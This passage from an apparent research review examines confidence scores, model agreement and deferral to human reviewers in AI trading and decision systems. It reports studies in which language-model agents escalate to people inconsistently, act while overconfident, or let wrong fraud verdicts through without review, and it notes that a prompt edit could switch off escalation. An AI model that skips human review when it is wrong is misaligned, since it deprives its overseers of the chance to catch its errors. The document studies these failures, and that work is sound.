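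The researchers also ran the full system day by day from 1 January to 18 February 2026, so it could not have seen future prices. They report that it earned higher returns at lower risk than the single-model traders. This test is better evidence, but it covers only three large technology shares over seven weeks. The full system also includes price indicators and a memory of past trades, so the result can't be credited to agreement alone.

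Filtering facts by agreement is more plausible than voting on the direction of a price. Whether revenue grew by 12% has a definite answer, and two agents that each invent a figure are unlikely to invent the same one. But a fact that every agent finds is probably already reflected in the price. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress correct evidence that only a minority of agents report, particularly when markets move fast or a company gets little coverage. That evidence may be the most valuable to an investor, and an analyst could check it before the system discards it.

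## Do confidence and agreement still work when the market changes?

Confidence scores and agreement between models both depend on patterns the models learned from past data, so they can stay the same when those patterns stop being profitable. If a signal reverses, the most confident trades become the worst ones, and models that learned the signal still agree. The system's recent results reveal the change only after trades have failed, and a small loss of accuracy can take years to confirm. In the financial studies discussed here, the system again held off trading or changed its positions instead of passing the decision to a person.

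### Changes in the market and in the system

The inputs can change while their relation to returns stays the same. Suppose a ranker is right on 56% of its trades on calm days and 51% on volatile days. If 80% of past days were calm, its average accuracy was 55%. In a year when only 30% of days are calm, it falls to 52.5%. A confidence score that distinguishes calm days from volatile ones remains calibrated, and a rule with a fixed cut-off correctly defers more trades. If the score is instead 0.55 on every trade, it is now 2.5 percentage points too high. The developer can correct it with importance weighting, which counts past cases more heavily when they resemble current ones. Rabanser and Papernot suggest this for selective prediction, and they treat distribution shift as a separate source of error from noisy outcomes and poor ranking.

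The relation between inputs and returns can change too. Shares might keep rising for weeks after good earnings news because investors react slowly, until enough funds trade on the pattern that it disappears. Importance weighting can't correct for this, because no past case shows the new relation.

A model's confidence can change even when the market doesn't, because the vendor of a language model that a fund rents may replace it with a new version. Suppose the fund divides the model's logits by a temperature of 10 to correct its confidence, and the logits of the two possible answers typically differ by 4, which gives a confidence of 0.60. If they differ by 8 in the new version, the same correction gives 0.69, and the trade passes a cut-off of 0.65 even though the evidence is the same. The fund can test the new version on stored cases before switching, but the new version's training data may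 include the outcomes of those cases.

The same problem affects backtests. Zhao and colleagues warn that memorised future information can contaminate a retrospective analysis. Suppose a language model has memorised the outcomes of 10% of the cases in a backtest and is right on 52% of the rest. Its accuracy is 56.8% in the backtest and 52% in live trading. If it is most confident on the memorised cases, the tenth of its answers with the highest confidence are all right in the backtest, but only about 52% of them are right in live trading. Other models trained on the same news would agree with it on the memorised cases. Both signals would then seem to fail as soon as the fund started trading, although nothing in the market had changed. Avoiding this requires every test case to be more recent than the model's training data.

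### When a signal reverses

Suppose a model gives a third of its trades a score of 0.52, a third 0.55 and a third 0.60, and the scores are calibrated. Then the signal behind them reverses, so the three groups are now right 48%, 45% and 40% of the time. The inputs look the same as before, so the model keeps giving the same scores.

| Trades kept | Right before the reversal | Right after the reversal |
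|---|---|---|
| All | 55.7% | 44.3% |
| Scored 0.55 or more | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Scored 0.60 | 60% | 40% |

A stricter threshold now selects worse trades. The AUROC falls from 0.54 to 0.46, so a wrong trade is more likely than a right one to have the higher score. Recalibrating on the old data would change nothing, because the scores are already perfectly calibrated on that data.

Deferral goes wrong in the same way. With the earlier example's stakes (a $10,000 gain or loss per trade and $400 per review), a reviewer who is right 52% of the time would now add an average of $2,000 to each trade scored 0.60 and $400 to each trade scored 0.52. But a rule that defers low scores sends the reviewer the trades scored 0.52 and lets the system place those scored 0.60, where review would add more.

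A signal can also fade without reversing. All three groups are then right half the time, and the threshold affects only the number of trades. The weakening of stated confidence as a signal on stock news in 2024 and 2025 looks more like fading than reversal.

Agreement offers no more protection than confidence does, because it doesn't depend on whether the calls turn out to be right. In the earlier example of three models with an error correlation of 0.6, 56.4% of unanimous calls are right. If all three models rely on the same signal and it reverses, they agree just as often, but only 43.6% of their unanimous calls are right. The drop is larger if the models' errors are independent, from 64.6% to 35.4%. The fund needs a model that relies on a different signal, and a low error correlation in the past doesn't prove that the fund has one.

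Overall results can hide a reversal that affects only part of the market. Suppose the signal reverses for technology shares, which make up 20% of the trades at every score. Keeping only trades scored 0.60 still raises overall accuracy from 53.4% to 56.0%, but lowers accuracy on technology shares from 44.3% to 40%. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that abstention usually improves average accuracy but can widen the gaps between groups, so it can appear to work well unless somebody checks each group.

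### Calibration on unfamiliar inputs

Much of the research on calibration under shift concerns image recognition. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse under shift even when a model keeps part of its accuracy. The paper also cites later work in which confidence-based estimates of accuracy became less reliable under shift. A fund might want such estimates because it can make them before outcomes are known. In the reversal above, however, average confidence would stay at 55.7% while accuracy was 44.3%.

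*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with 420 models and eight tasks, including the assessment of mammograms and eye scans. It used realistic shifts, such as a new scanner or a different group of patients. Averaging the probabilities of three models improved calibration both with and without a shift. Under shift, correcting each model before averaging gave better calibration than correcting the average.

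The methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on data like the original training set. A fund that adjusts its scores for a crisis could therefore send people too many or too few trades in ordinary months. Methods designed for shift did not consistently beat simpler ones. Adding a small number of unrelated images to the calibration data helped single models but often harmed averages of several models.

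*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that standard corrections fitted to ordinary data helped under mild shifts, but could leave a model worse calibrated than no correction under severe ones. This can happen if a model's confidence scores were too low on past data. The correction raises them, and they are then too high when accuracy falls.

These results apply mainly to changes in inputs. A new camera changes how an image of the eye looks, but not whether the eye is diseased. In a market, the link between input and outcome can also change, so the same earnings surprise can lead to a price rise one year and a fall the next. Averaging several models is a sensible precaution against unfamiliar data, but we have little reason to expect it to help when a signal reverses.

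### Crowded trades in August 2007

Models at different firms can also agree, and their agreement can itself change prices. In the week of 6 August 2007, several quantitative hedge funds that bought some shares and bet against others had unprecedented losses. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011) attributes the losses to funds cutting similar portfolios at the same time, and to market makers (traders who stand ready to buy when others sell and to sell when others buy) temporarily withdrawing capital from 8 August.

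To see how such a chain of sales works, suppose a fund has $100 million of capital, holds $400 million of shares and has bet against another $400 million. When another fund with similar positions has to sell, the shares that both hold fall by 1%, and the ones they bet against rise by 1%. The first fund loses $8 million, which leaves $92 million of capital supporting $800 million of positions. To get back to its original ratio of eight to one, it must cut its positions by $64 million, and its trades move prices further in the same direction. If 20 funds are in this situation, together they make $1.28 billion of these trades.

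Confidence can rise during such a sell-off. One common buy signal is a high ratio of a share's book value to its market price. Forced selling lowers the price, which raises the ratio, so a model that uses this signal will rate the share more highly as the fund's losses grow. The fund's models may also continue to agree, since the same price fall makes the share cheaper by all of their measures.

Khandani and Lo relied on indirect evidence, mainly simulated portfolios built on five valuation factors. The simulations suggest that the unwinding began in July and continued until the end of the year, with a short burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the open until 1:00 p.m. Khandani and Lo also simulated a market-making strategy, which lost money in the week of 6 August but was profitable before and after it. This pattern fits a temporary shortage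 of buyers better than a lasting failure of the signals, although the researchers call their explanation a conjecture.

In the original version of the paper, Khandani and Lo quote Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such day would be practically impossible if returns followed a normal distribution with the volatility the models assumed. His statement is therefore evidence that the models' risk estimates were wrong. Those estimates came from a period when these funds were not all trying to sell.

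A fund can't see its competitors' models, but if its own models all use well-known factors, their agreement makes it more likely that other funds hold the same shares. Language models from different companies share many errors, so agents built on them could also end up in the same trades, though the evidence for shared errors comes from exams and documents rather than portfolios. A person might learn from a broker that other funds are selling, which is information none of the fund's models would have. That could justify asking a person whether to reduce the whole portfolio. Asking about single trades would be less useful, because their selling affects all of the fund's trades.

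### A stock ranker in 2024

In *When Alpha Breaks*, Ursina Sanderink tests decisions about both single shares and the whole strategy. The system uses a set of decision trees to rank up to 100 AI-related US shares by their expected return over the next 20 trading days, relative to a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100. Its inputs are past returns, volatility and trading volume. The walk-forward test runs from February 2016 to February 2025. Sanderink chose all the settings using data up to the end of 2023 and held out the last 14 months.

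The ranker got much worse in the holdout, which included a rally in AI shares and a change in which of them led the market. Its average RankIC fell from 0.072 to 0.010. RankIC is the correlation between the ranking of the scores and the ranking of later returns, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. For versions that forecast returns over 90 days, the average fell from 0.192 to −0.021, so higher scores were weakly associated with lower returns.

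#### Uncertainty about single shares

A second model estimates how wrong the ranking of each share is likely to be. If a share is ranked at the 90th percentile and its return lands at the 40th, the error is 0.50. The uncertainty score is the predicted error minus an allowance for unavoidable noise. In the holdout, the score had an AUROC of 0.583 for identifying shares with above-median errors. The average error rose steadily from the least uncertain fifth of shares to the most uncertain fifth, and the gap was wider than before 2024. The preprint presents this as a sign that the score is robust to changes in the market.

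There is a less favourable explanation. A share in the middle of the ranking can be wrong by at most 50 percentile points, while one at the top can be wrong by 100. Even if a ranker had no skill at all, anyone could predict which shares would have the largest errors from their distance to the middle rank. The last row of this table shows the errors that such a rule would produce:

| Average error by fifth, least to most uncertain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
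|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | 0.265 | 0.267 | 0.297 | 0.354 | 0.400 |
| Holdout | 0.253 | 0.275 | 0.308 | 0.366 | 0.427 |
| No skill, sorted by distance from the middle rank | 0.253 | 0.273 | 0.313 | 0.373 | 0.453 |

The holdout figures are close to the no-skill ones, and the no-skill rule would have an AUROC of about 0.60, slightly above the reported 0.583. The wider separation in 2024 may therefore result from the ranker's loss of skill. Sanderink compared the uncertainty score with the absolute size of the ranker's score and found that the absolute size was a much poorer guide to errors. But a share with a large absolute score doesn't always have an extreme rank, for example when the ranker predicts a positive return for most shares.

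The link with rank also creates a problem for deferral. The median correlation between a share's uncertainty and the absolute size of its score was 0.616 over 1,865 trading days. The portfolio buys the ten highest-ranked shares and bets against the ten lowest. A firm that sent the most uncertain shares to a person would therefore hand over many of the model's strongest picks. This could still be worthwhile if the reviewer judged those shares better than the model did, but the uncertainty score doesn't show that they are bad trades. Sanderink's preferred rule keeps them and cuts the weight of the most uncertain 15% by 30%.

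#### Detecting a failure of the whole strategy

Sanderink averaged uncertainty over all the shares on each day, but this average was no better than chance at identifying days on which the ranking failed (AUROC about 0.50). It was 0.259 during the worst months of 2024 and 0.271 at other times. The average probably changes little because a share's rank is the most important input to the uncertainty model, and every day has the same range of ranks.

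The VIX, an index of expected US share-price volatility, was no better, with an AUROC of 0.449. This figure is doubtful because the preprint puts the VIX, on average, at the 97th percentile of its past year in the first half of 2023, when the index was mostly lower than in 2022. If the percentile was reversed in the test, correcting it would give an AUROC of 0.551, which is still weak.

A gate based mainly on the ranker's own recent results did much better. It combines a moving average of RankIC, calculated only from predictions whose 20-day returns are already known, with measures of input drift and disagreement with a second ranker. The gate's score reached an AUROC of 0.721. Recent results alone reached 0.715, so drift and disagreement together added almost nothing.

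The AUROC of 0.72 may be too high, because the preprint defines a good day by the latest RankIC for which returns are known, and the gate's moving average appears to include that same value. The latest 20 values, whose return periods overlap, carry about 37% of the weight in that average. If the code follows the text, the AUROC partly measures how well the gate matches a result already included in its input, which is weaker evidence about the trades placed that day.

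The gate's decisions over the whole test were as follows:

| Decision | Good days | Bad days | Share of good days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 937 | 234 | 80.0% |
| Stand aside | 527 | 520 | 50.3% |
| All days | 1,464 | 754 | 66.0% |

The gate separated good days from bad ones to some extent, but 527 of the 1,047 days when it kept the strategy out of the market were good ones. The firm could ask a person about those 1,047 days instead of moving to cash. If the person judged 60% of both the good and the bad days correctly, the strategy would trade on 316 good days and 208 bad ones. If the person guessed at random, it would trade on about as many good days as bad ones.

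#### Returns and limits

Standing aside did not clearly help investors. In one table in the preprint, the equally weighted portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 2.73 without the gate and 1.93 with it. The gated portfolio traded on 53% of days, and skipping trades at random would have lowered the ratio to about 1.98 (2.73 × √0.53). In the holdout, the ratio was 1.65 without the gate and −0.32 with it. Sanderink warns that the ratios are not directly comparable because a gated portfolio earns nothing while it stands aside, but an investor deciding whether to use the gate would still have to compare them.

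The ranking and the portfolio also performed very differently in 2024. RankIC covers all the shares, while the portfolio holds only the 20 at the extremes. Despite the poor ranking, a version that adjusted positions for volatility had a simulated Sharpe ratio of 2.34 in the holdout. A gate based on RankIC can therefore stop a strategy that is still making money.

*When Alpha Breaks* is a single-author preprint about one narrow group of shares. With only 14 monthly returns, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.93. The reported results also differ between passages, with the preferred rule's holdout Sharpe ratio given as 0.925, 0.906 and 0.316. For a rule that gives uncertain shares less weight, after an adjustment for the link between uncertainty and signal strength, the ratio is 0.953 in a table and −0.450 in the text. When the preprint's prediction intervals use information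 available at the time, their coverage varies between shares with low, medium and high uncertainty by 0.8 percentage points in one passage and by at least 4.2 in another. The direction of the findings on uncertainty is believable, but the financial results are too inconsistent to support a choice between rules.

### How long a failure takes to detect

A gate that depends on results can't react until those results are available. In March 2024, the ranker's RankIC was −0.112, but the score that controls Sanderink's gate was still normal because the 20-day returns were not yet available. The gate closed in April and stayed closed in May, after the March losses had happened. The equally weighted portfolio's largest fall during the crisis was 7.4% with or without the gate.

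Noise adds to the wait. Suppose a system used to be right with probability p₀, and the firm wants to detect a fall to p₁. With a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of independent trades it needs is

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

The last column of this table shows the expected loss over those trades, compared with standing aside, at the stakes and trading costs in the earlier example:

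| Fall in accuracy | Trades needed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 38 | $79,800 |
| 55% to 45% | 154 | $169,400 |
| 55% to 50% | 615 | $61,500 |
| 53% to 50% | 1,714 | $171,400 |

A strong signal that reverses is the easiest failure to find. Detecting a fall from 55% to 50% takes about 615 trades, or nearly two and a half years at one trade a day. A portfolio that makes 20 trades a month would also need about two and a half years if the trades were independent. If the results within a month have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, 20 trades contain as much information as seven independent ones, and detecting the fall takes more than seven years.

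Checking more often shortens the wait to detect a failure but produces more false alarms. If a firm runs a separate 5% test on each month's trades, a system that is working normally will fail at least one test in 46% of years. The firm can use a stricter test, but then it needs more trades to detect a real failure. Measuring profits instead of counting right and wrong calls may help if the failing trades are also the large ones, but a few unusual returns can dominate the measurement.

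A person doesn't have to wait for 615 outcomes if the cause of the failure is visible. An analyst might know that a data supplier has changed a definition, or that a new rule has removed the reason for a trade. A firm could use a statistical warning that is too weak to justify closing the strategy as a reason to look for such a cause. The benefit depends on whether the analyst can tell a real change from a run of bad luck, which is hard to do from the returns that triggered the warning.

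### Conformal intervals that adapt

Ordinary conformal prediction needs past and future errors to be interchangeable, so one response to a changing market is to calibrate only on recent or similar periods. *Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi, 2026) applies this approach to an automated trading model that proposes a portfolio of nine US sector funds. A language model turns each day's documents into a description of current risks, and the system uses past errors from similar conditions to estimate how large a loss the portfolio might face. If the estimated loss exceeds a limit, the system replaces the proposal with the nearest acceptable portfolio.

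In tests on later data, the proposed portfolios exceeded the limit on 4.05% of days. The executed portfolios never did, because the system executes only portfolios that meet the limit, so this result doesn't show that the limit was set well or that actual losses were smaller. The annual return fell from 12.7% to 11.7%. Zarei and colleagues don't claim that grouping similar periods makes the errors from those periods fully interchangeable.

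Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops the assumption. It adjusts the intervals after each outcome. Let α be the share of outcomes that the developer is willing to miss, such as 0.20 for an 80% interval, and let αₜ be the setting the system uses on day t. A lower setting makes the interval wider. After each outcome, the system updates the setting:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

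where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.20 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the setting by 0.008 and each hit raises it by 0.002. Four hits therefore cancel one miss, and the setting is stable only when the interval misses 20% of the time.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates over T days. The average miss rate differs from α by exactly |α₁ − αₜ₊₁|/(γT), taking t = T. If the setting drops below 0, the system uses an infinitely wide interval, which can't miss, so the setting rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and must miss. The setting therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the difference is at most

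(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

This holds for any sequence of outcomes, including crashes and reversals, as long as the system receives each outcome before it makes the next forecast. But the bound is loose over short periods. Starting at α₁ = 0.20 with γ = 0.01, it allows the miss rate to differ from its target by up to 32 percentage points after 250 trading days and 8 points after 1,000. With γ = 0.05, the limits are about 7 and 2 points, but the intervals change width more abruptly. For 20-day returns, the corrections also start about a month late.

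Zhao and colleagues mention adaptive methods as a possible way to deal with distribution shift in financial forecasts. But the guarantee these methods offer, like the ordinary one, holds only on average, so the misses can still fall on the days that matter most.

A bigger problem for deciding which trades to defer is that the width of an interval depends very little on whether the forecast has the right sign, because most of a share's daily return is noise. Suppose daily returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2%, forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2%, and the correlation between the two is 0.1. The forecasts then have the right sign 53.2% of the time. If the signal reverses, so that the correlation becomes −0.1, they have the right sign only 46.8% of the time, but the coverage of an 80% interval falls only to 79.1%. An adaptive method would restore the lost coverage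 by making the interval about 2% wider. A rule that defers trades with unusually wide intervals would barely react to this, and the system would keep placing trades that are in the wrong direction more often than not.

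## Does a language-model agent escalate when it is unsure?

Language-model agents do not reliably escalate when they are unsure. Models that decide when to ask a person differ widely in how accurate they must be before they act, and many barely adjust when errors become more serious. A simple program that compares the model's stated confidence with a cut-off is usually better than the model at deciding when to escalate, although any error in that confidence also affects the program's decisions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from outside finance.

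### Two ways to build the handover

In one design, the model supplies a proposal and a score, and ordinary code passes the decision to a person if the score is below a cut-off. *ReDAct* (2026) works this way, except that a larger model takes over instead of a person. In the other design, the agent itself decides when to ask for help, for example by using a tool that messages the portfolio manager.

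In the second design, the agent needs a well-calibrated score and must also weigh the cost of an error against the cost of a review. Suppose an agent is right on 70% of the decisions it scores at 0.70. If an error costs twice as much as a review, the average cost of acting is 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 times the cost of a review, so the agent should act. If an error costs four times as much as a review, that average rises to 1.2 times, so the agent should ask for a review even though its score is still 0.70.

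Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, breaks the task into parts that can fail separately. The model needs a permitted way to decline and a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and it has to compare that estimate with the threshold.

### The escalation points of eight models

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested the second design with eight models from four families. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served only as a robustness check.

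The researchers varied the accuracy of the model's predictions by giving it a hint from a simple decision tree, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, saw it again in a second turn, and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. Most conditions had 250 scenarios.

All eight models escalated less often as accuracy rose, but from very different levels. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line through the escalation rates and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. They call this the implicit threshold. The prompts in this test did not mention costs, so no single threshold was correct. The last column below shows how many times more an error would have to cost than a review for each threshold to be optimal:

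| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if it were always right. Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model has a higher threshold than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini has a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Switching models could therefore make a firm's review queue several times longer or shorter, even with the same instructions.

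The researchers also removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. On this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in single conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. These inferred estimates are less reliable than the thresholds because they assume that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy.

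### A worked case

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that a correct action costs nothing, a wrong one costs c_w and a review costs c_ℓ. Chow's rule applies in this setting, so the agent should escalate when its accuracy is below 1 − c_ℓ/c_w. If a review costs $400 and an error costs $1,600, the threshold is 75%.

If an agent is 65% accurate on a decision, acting costs an average of 0.35 × $1,600 = $560, while a review costs $400. Qwen3.5-9B, with its threshold of 56%, would usually act, which costs $160 more than a review. At 85% accuracy, acting costs an average of $240, but GPT-5-nano would usually request a review, which costs $160 more than acting.

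Now suppose that accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across many decisions, and treat each implicit threshold as a sharp cut-off:

| Policy | Share escalated | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold, 75% | 50% | $300 |
| GPT-5-nano, 91% | 82% | $341 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 56% | 12% | $358 |
| Escalate everything | 100% | $400 |
| Act on everything | 0% | $400 |

The optimal rule saves $100 per decision compared with having no rule. Qwen3.5-9B achieves $42 of that saving and GPT-5-nano $59. A miscalibrated estimate has the same effect as a wrong threshold. If an agent overestimates its accuracy by ten points and applies the 75% cut-off to that estimate, it escalates only when its true accuracy is below 65%.

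### Reasoning, stated costs and fine-tuning

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, and varied how much the models reasoned before replying. They counted a decision as correct if it matched the 75% rule:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No stated costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
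| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only when it had both cost information and extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini improved with either one, so the claim in the paper's introduction that cost information alone has no effect is too strong. Even with both, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight, although the prompt contained the accuracy figure and the cost ratio. The runs with extended reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so the percentages are rough.

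DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The fine-tuned model matched the optimal rule on 98% to 100% of cases, including the film task, which they had left out of the training.

This shows that a model can learn to do the comparison, but the hint supplied p, and estimating p is the harder problem. Without the hint, the trained model made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At a cost ratio of four, its decisions were right only 48% to 68% of the time. The results without the hint are more relevant to trading, because a trading agent is never reliably told that its next trade has a 53% chance of success.

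### Do decisions follow stated confidence?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, examined abstention rather than deferral. Ten models earned one point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and scored zero for abstaining. The prompt stated λ, which went up to 100. A model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

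The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty for wrong answers rose. Their stated confidence also stayed level, so they weren't justifying their answers by claiming to be more certain. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers also calculated how each model would have scored if a program had applied the optimal cut-off to its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% at penalties of 10 or more, well below the required 91%. Its choices matched the cut-off rule on only 26% of questions. Its score, divided by 1 + λ to make penalties comparable, was −0.54 when it made its own choices and −0.09 when the program chose. All ten models scored higher when the program chose, by 0.31 to 0.69.

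The outside rule clearly did better than the model's own judgement, but all ten scores were still negative, so a program that abstained on every question would have beaten them all with a score of zero. Much of the improvement therefore came from answering fewer questions. The models' confidence on this exam was far too high, with calibration errors of 0.47 to 0.85, so the outside rule still let through many wrong answers. On easy school mathematics, where GPT-5-nano was underconfident, the rule made its score slightly worse.

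### Evidence that some models do use confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with no way to abstain, and measured their confidence from token probabilities. In a later test, they told each model to rate its confidence silently and to ask another model for advice if the rating fell below a given threshold. This is deferral, though not to a person. Requests for advice rose with the threshold, and GPT-4o's confidence in the first test was about as strong a predictor of whether it asked for advice as the threshold was.

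The researchers also changed Gemma 3 27B's internal activity directly. Adding a pattern associated with high confidence cut the model's abstention rate to 7%, and adding the opposite pattern raised it to 66.5%. Confidence therefore influences whether that model abstains.

However, the models did not follow the rule in their instructions. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it already asked for advice half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma barely responded to thresholds below 80% until the researchers reworded the prompt.

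Differences in the prompts and the models tested may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models the threshold and a procedure for applying it, while Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty, from which the models had to work out the threshold. But stating the threshold doesn't always help. Moon stated it to small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 did not increase abstention. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. A high escalation rate can therefore result from the prompt's wording, so the firm can't infer from the rate alone that the agent is weighing costs.

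Training did not remove this sensitivity. Moon fine-tuned one model to abstain according to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% after Moon added a request to keep replies short. If a trading agent behaved like this, someone editing its prompt could accidentally switch off escalation.

Moon's results also limit the case for an outside rule. A cut-off on recalibrated confidence clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. But when Moon calibrated the cut-off on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse than never answering at a threshold of 0.75. Confidence scores in markets have the same weakness to distribution shift.

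### What does not carry over to trading

The biggest difference from investment decisions is how reliable the human reviewer is. *Act or Escalate?* treats the recorded human decision as the right answer, so escalation always fixes the error and costs only labour. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the agent should escalate when p is below q − c_ℓ/c_w, which is another form of the expected-value rule for deferral. In the earlier trading example, a review costs $400 and the difference between a right and a wrong trade is $20,000, so c_ℓ/c_w is 0.02. The threshold would be 98% with a perfect reviewer, but it is 52% with one who is right 54% of the time. An agent trained to use the 98% threshold would send almost every trade to a person, including many that the person would judge worse than the agent.

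The tasks are also binary, and the agent can only implement or escalate, while a trading agent can place a smaller order or make no trade. The costs in the experiments are known and fixed, but in a market they depend on position size, volatility and the length of the review queue.

None of the experiments includes a price that moves while the person is deciding, or a decision made in steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deferral can help most before an agent commits to a course of action, and may help less as the effects of earlier actions build up. If an agent asks for help after selling half of a large holding, the reviewer can decide only what to do with the other half.

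### Financial agents in 2026

None of the 2026 work on trading agents discussed here tests whether an agent asks for help on the trades it would get wrong. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, finds that many system designs include risk controls but that researchers rarely test those controls in isolation. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for stock-trading agents, requires a confidence figure with each decision and lets the agent abstain. In *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026), which studies how to split a large order into smaller ones, higher model confidence was associated with better execution. Although the study did not test escalation, this result suggests that a rule outside the model might be able to use the model's confidence to decide when to escalate.

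The closest financial test, *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), had an agent investigate 60 cases that a classifier had already scored. The agent could return "escalate" instead of a verdict. It reached the right verdict in 39 cases, four fewer than the classifier alone. The researchers then added a rule that also escalated cases where the agent contradicted a fairly confident classifier. Together, the rule and the agent's own requests sent only two cases to a person, so at least 19 wrong verdicts would have gone through without review. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the rule after seeing the errors.

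Owners of deployed systems can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which actions need approval. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 at live market prices without real money. The owner marks whether the system may execute each trading rule by itself or needs confirmation, so the agent's confidence doesn't affect which orders need approval. Only 12 share orders went through the approval queue in about seven weeks, and the owner approved 11.

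For the first two and a half weeks, the owner also had to approve changes that the agent proposed to its own strategies. His six decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, and one took more than three days because of a weekend. He rejected two proposals to buy after prices had risen, because he expected semiconductor shares to fall back. Zhang and Li describe the agent's argument for these proposals as coherent, but it did not include the owner's concern. An agent that asked for help only when it was unsure might well have made both changes without asking.

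## Do people decide better on the cases handed to them?

None of the investment studies discussed here gave people the cases where a model was unsure or several models disagreed, and then measured whether the people did better. The closest evidence compares people and models on all cases, and it gives little sign that analysts predict returns better than language models. People have a clearer advantage in catching factual and arithmetic mistakes, but models often make those mistakes without appearing unsure.

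### Cases that are hard for both

If the cases that are hard for a model are also hard for a person, the person's overall accuracy overstates what deferral gains. Suppose a system handles 1,000 decisions and defers the 200 with the lowest confidence. The accuracy figures here are invented:

| Decisions | Model would be right | Person would be right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kept | 424 (53%) | 440 (55%) | 16 |
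| 200 deferred | 101 (50.5%) | 102 (51%) | 1 |
| All 1,000 | 525 (52.5%) | 542 (54.2%) | 17 |

On the deferred cases, the person gets one more decision right than the model would have. That is worth $20,000 at the stakes used earlier, but the 200 reviews cost $80,000 at $400 each, so the firm loses $60,000.

Comparing the person's overall accuracy of 54.2% with the model's 50.5% on the deferred cases is a mistake, because the two percentages describe different sets of cases. The firm could easily have made this comparison and expected a profit, since it gives 7.4 more right decisions, worth $148,000.

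The person's advantage on the deferred cases can be split into three parts:

advantage on deferred cases = overall advantage + model's drop − person's drop,

where each drop is the difference between overall accuracy and accuracy on the deferred cases. In the example, this is 1.7 + 2.0 − 3.2 = 0.5 percentage points. Selecting cases by low confidence therefore beats selecting them at random only if the person's accuracy drops by less than the model's. Here it drops by more, and 200 random cases would have produced 3.4 extra right decisions, worth $68,000. That still doesn't pay for the reviews, but it is better than $20,000.

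How much the person's accuracy drops probably depends on why the model is unsure. It will fall to about 50% if the outcome depends on future news, but may not drop at all if the model is unsure only because it lacks a document the person has read. If the person were still right on 55% of the deferred cases, they would add nine right decisions, and the firm would make $100,000 after paying for the reviews.

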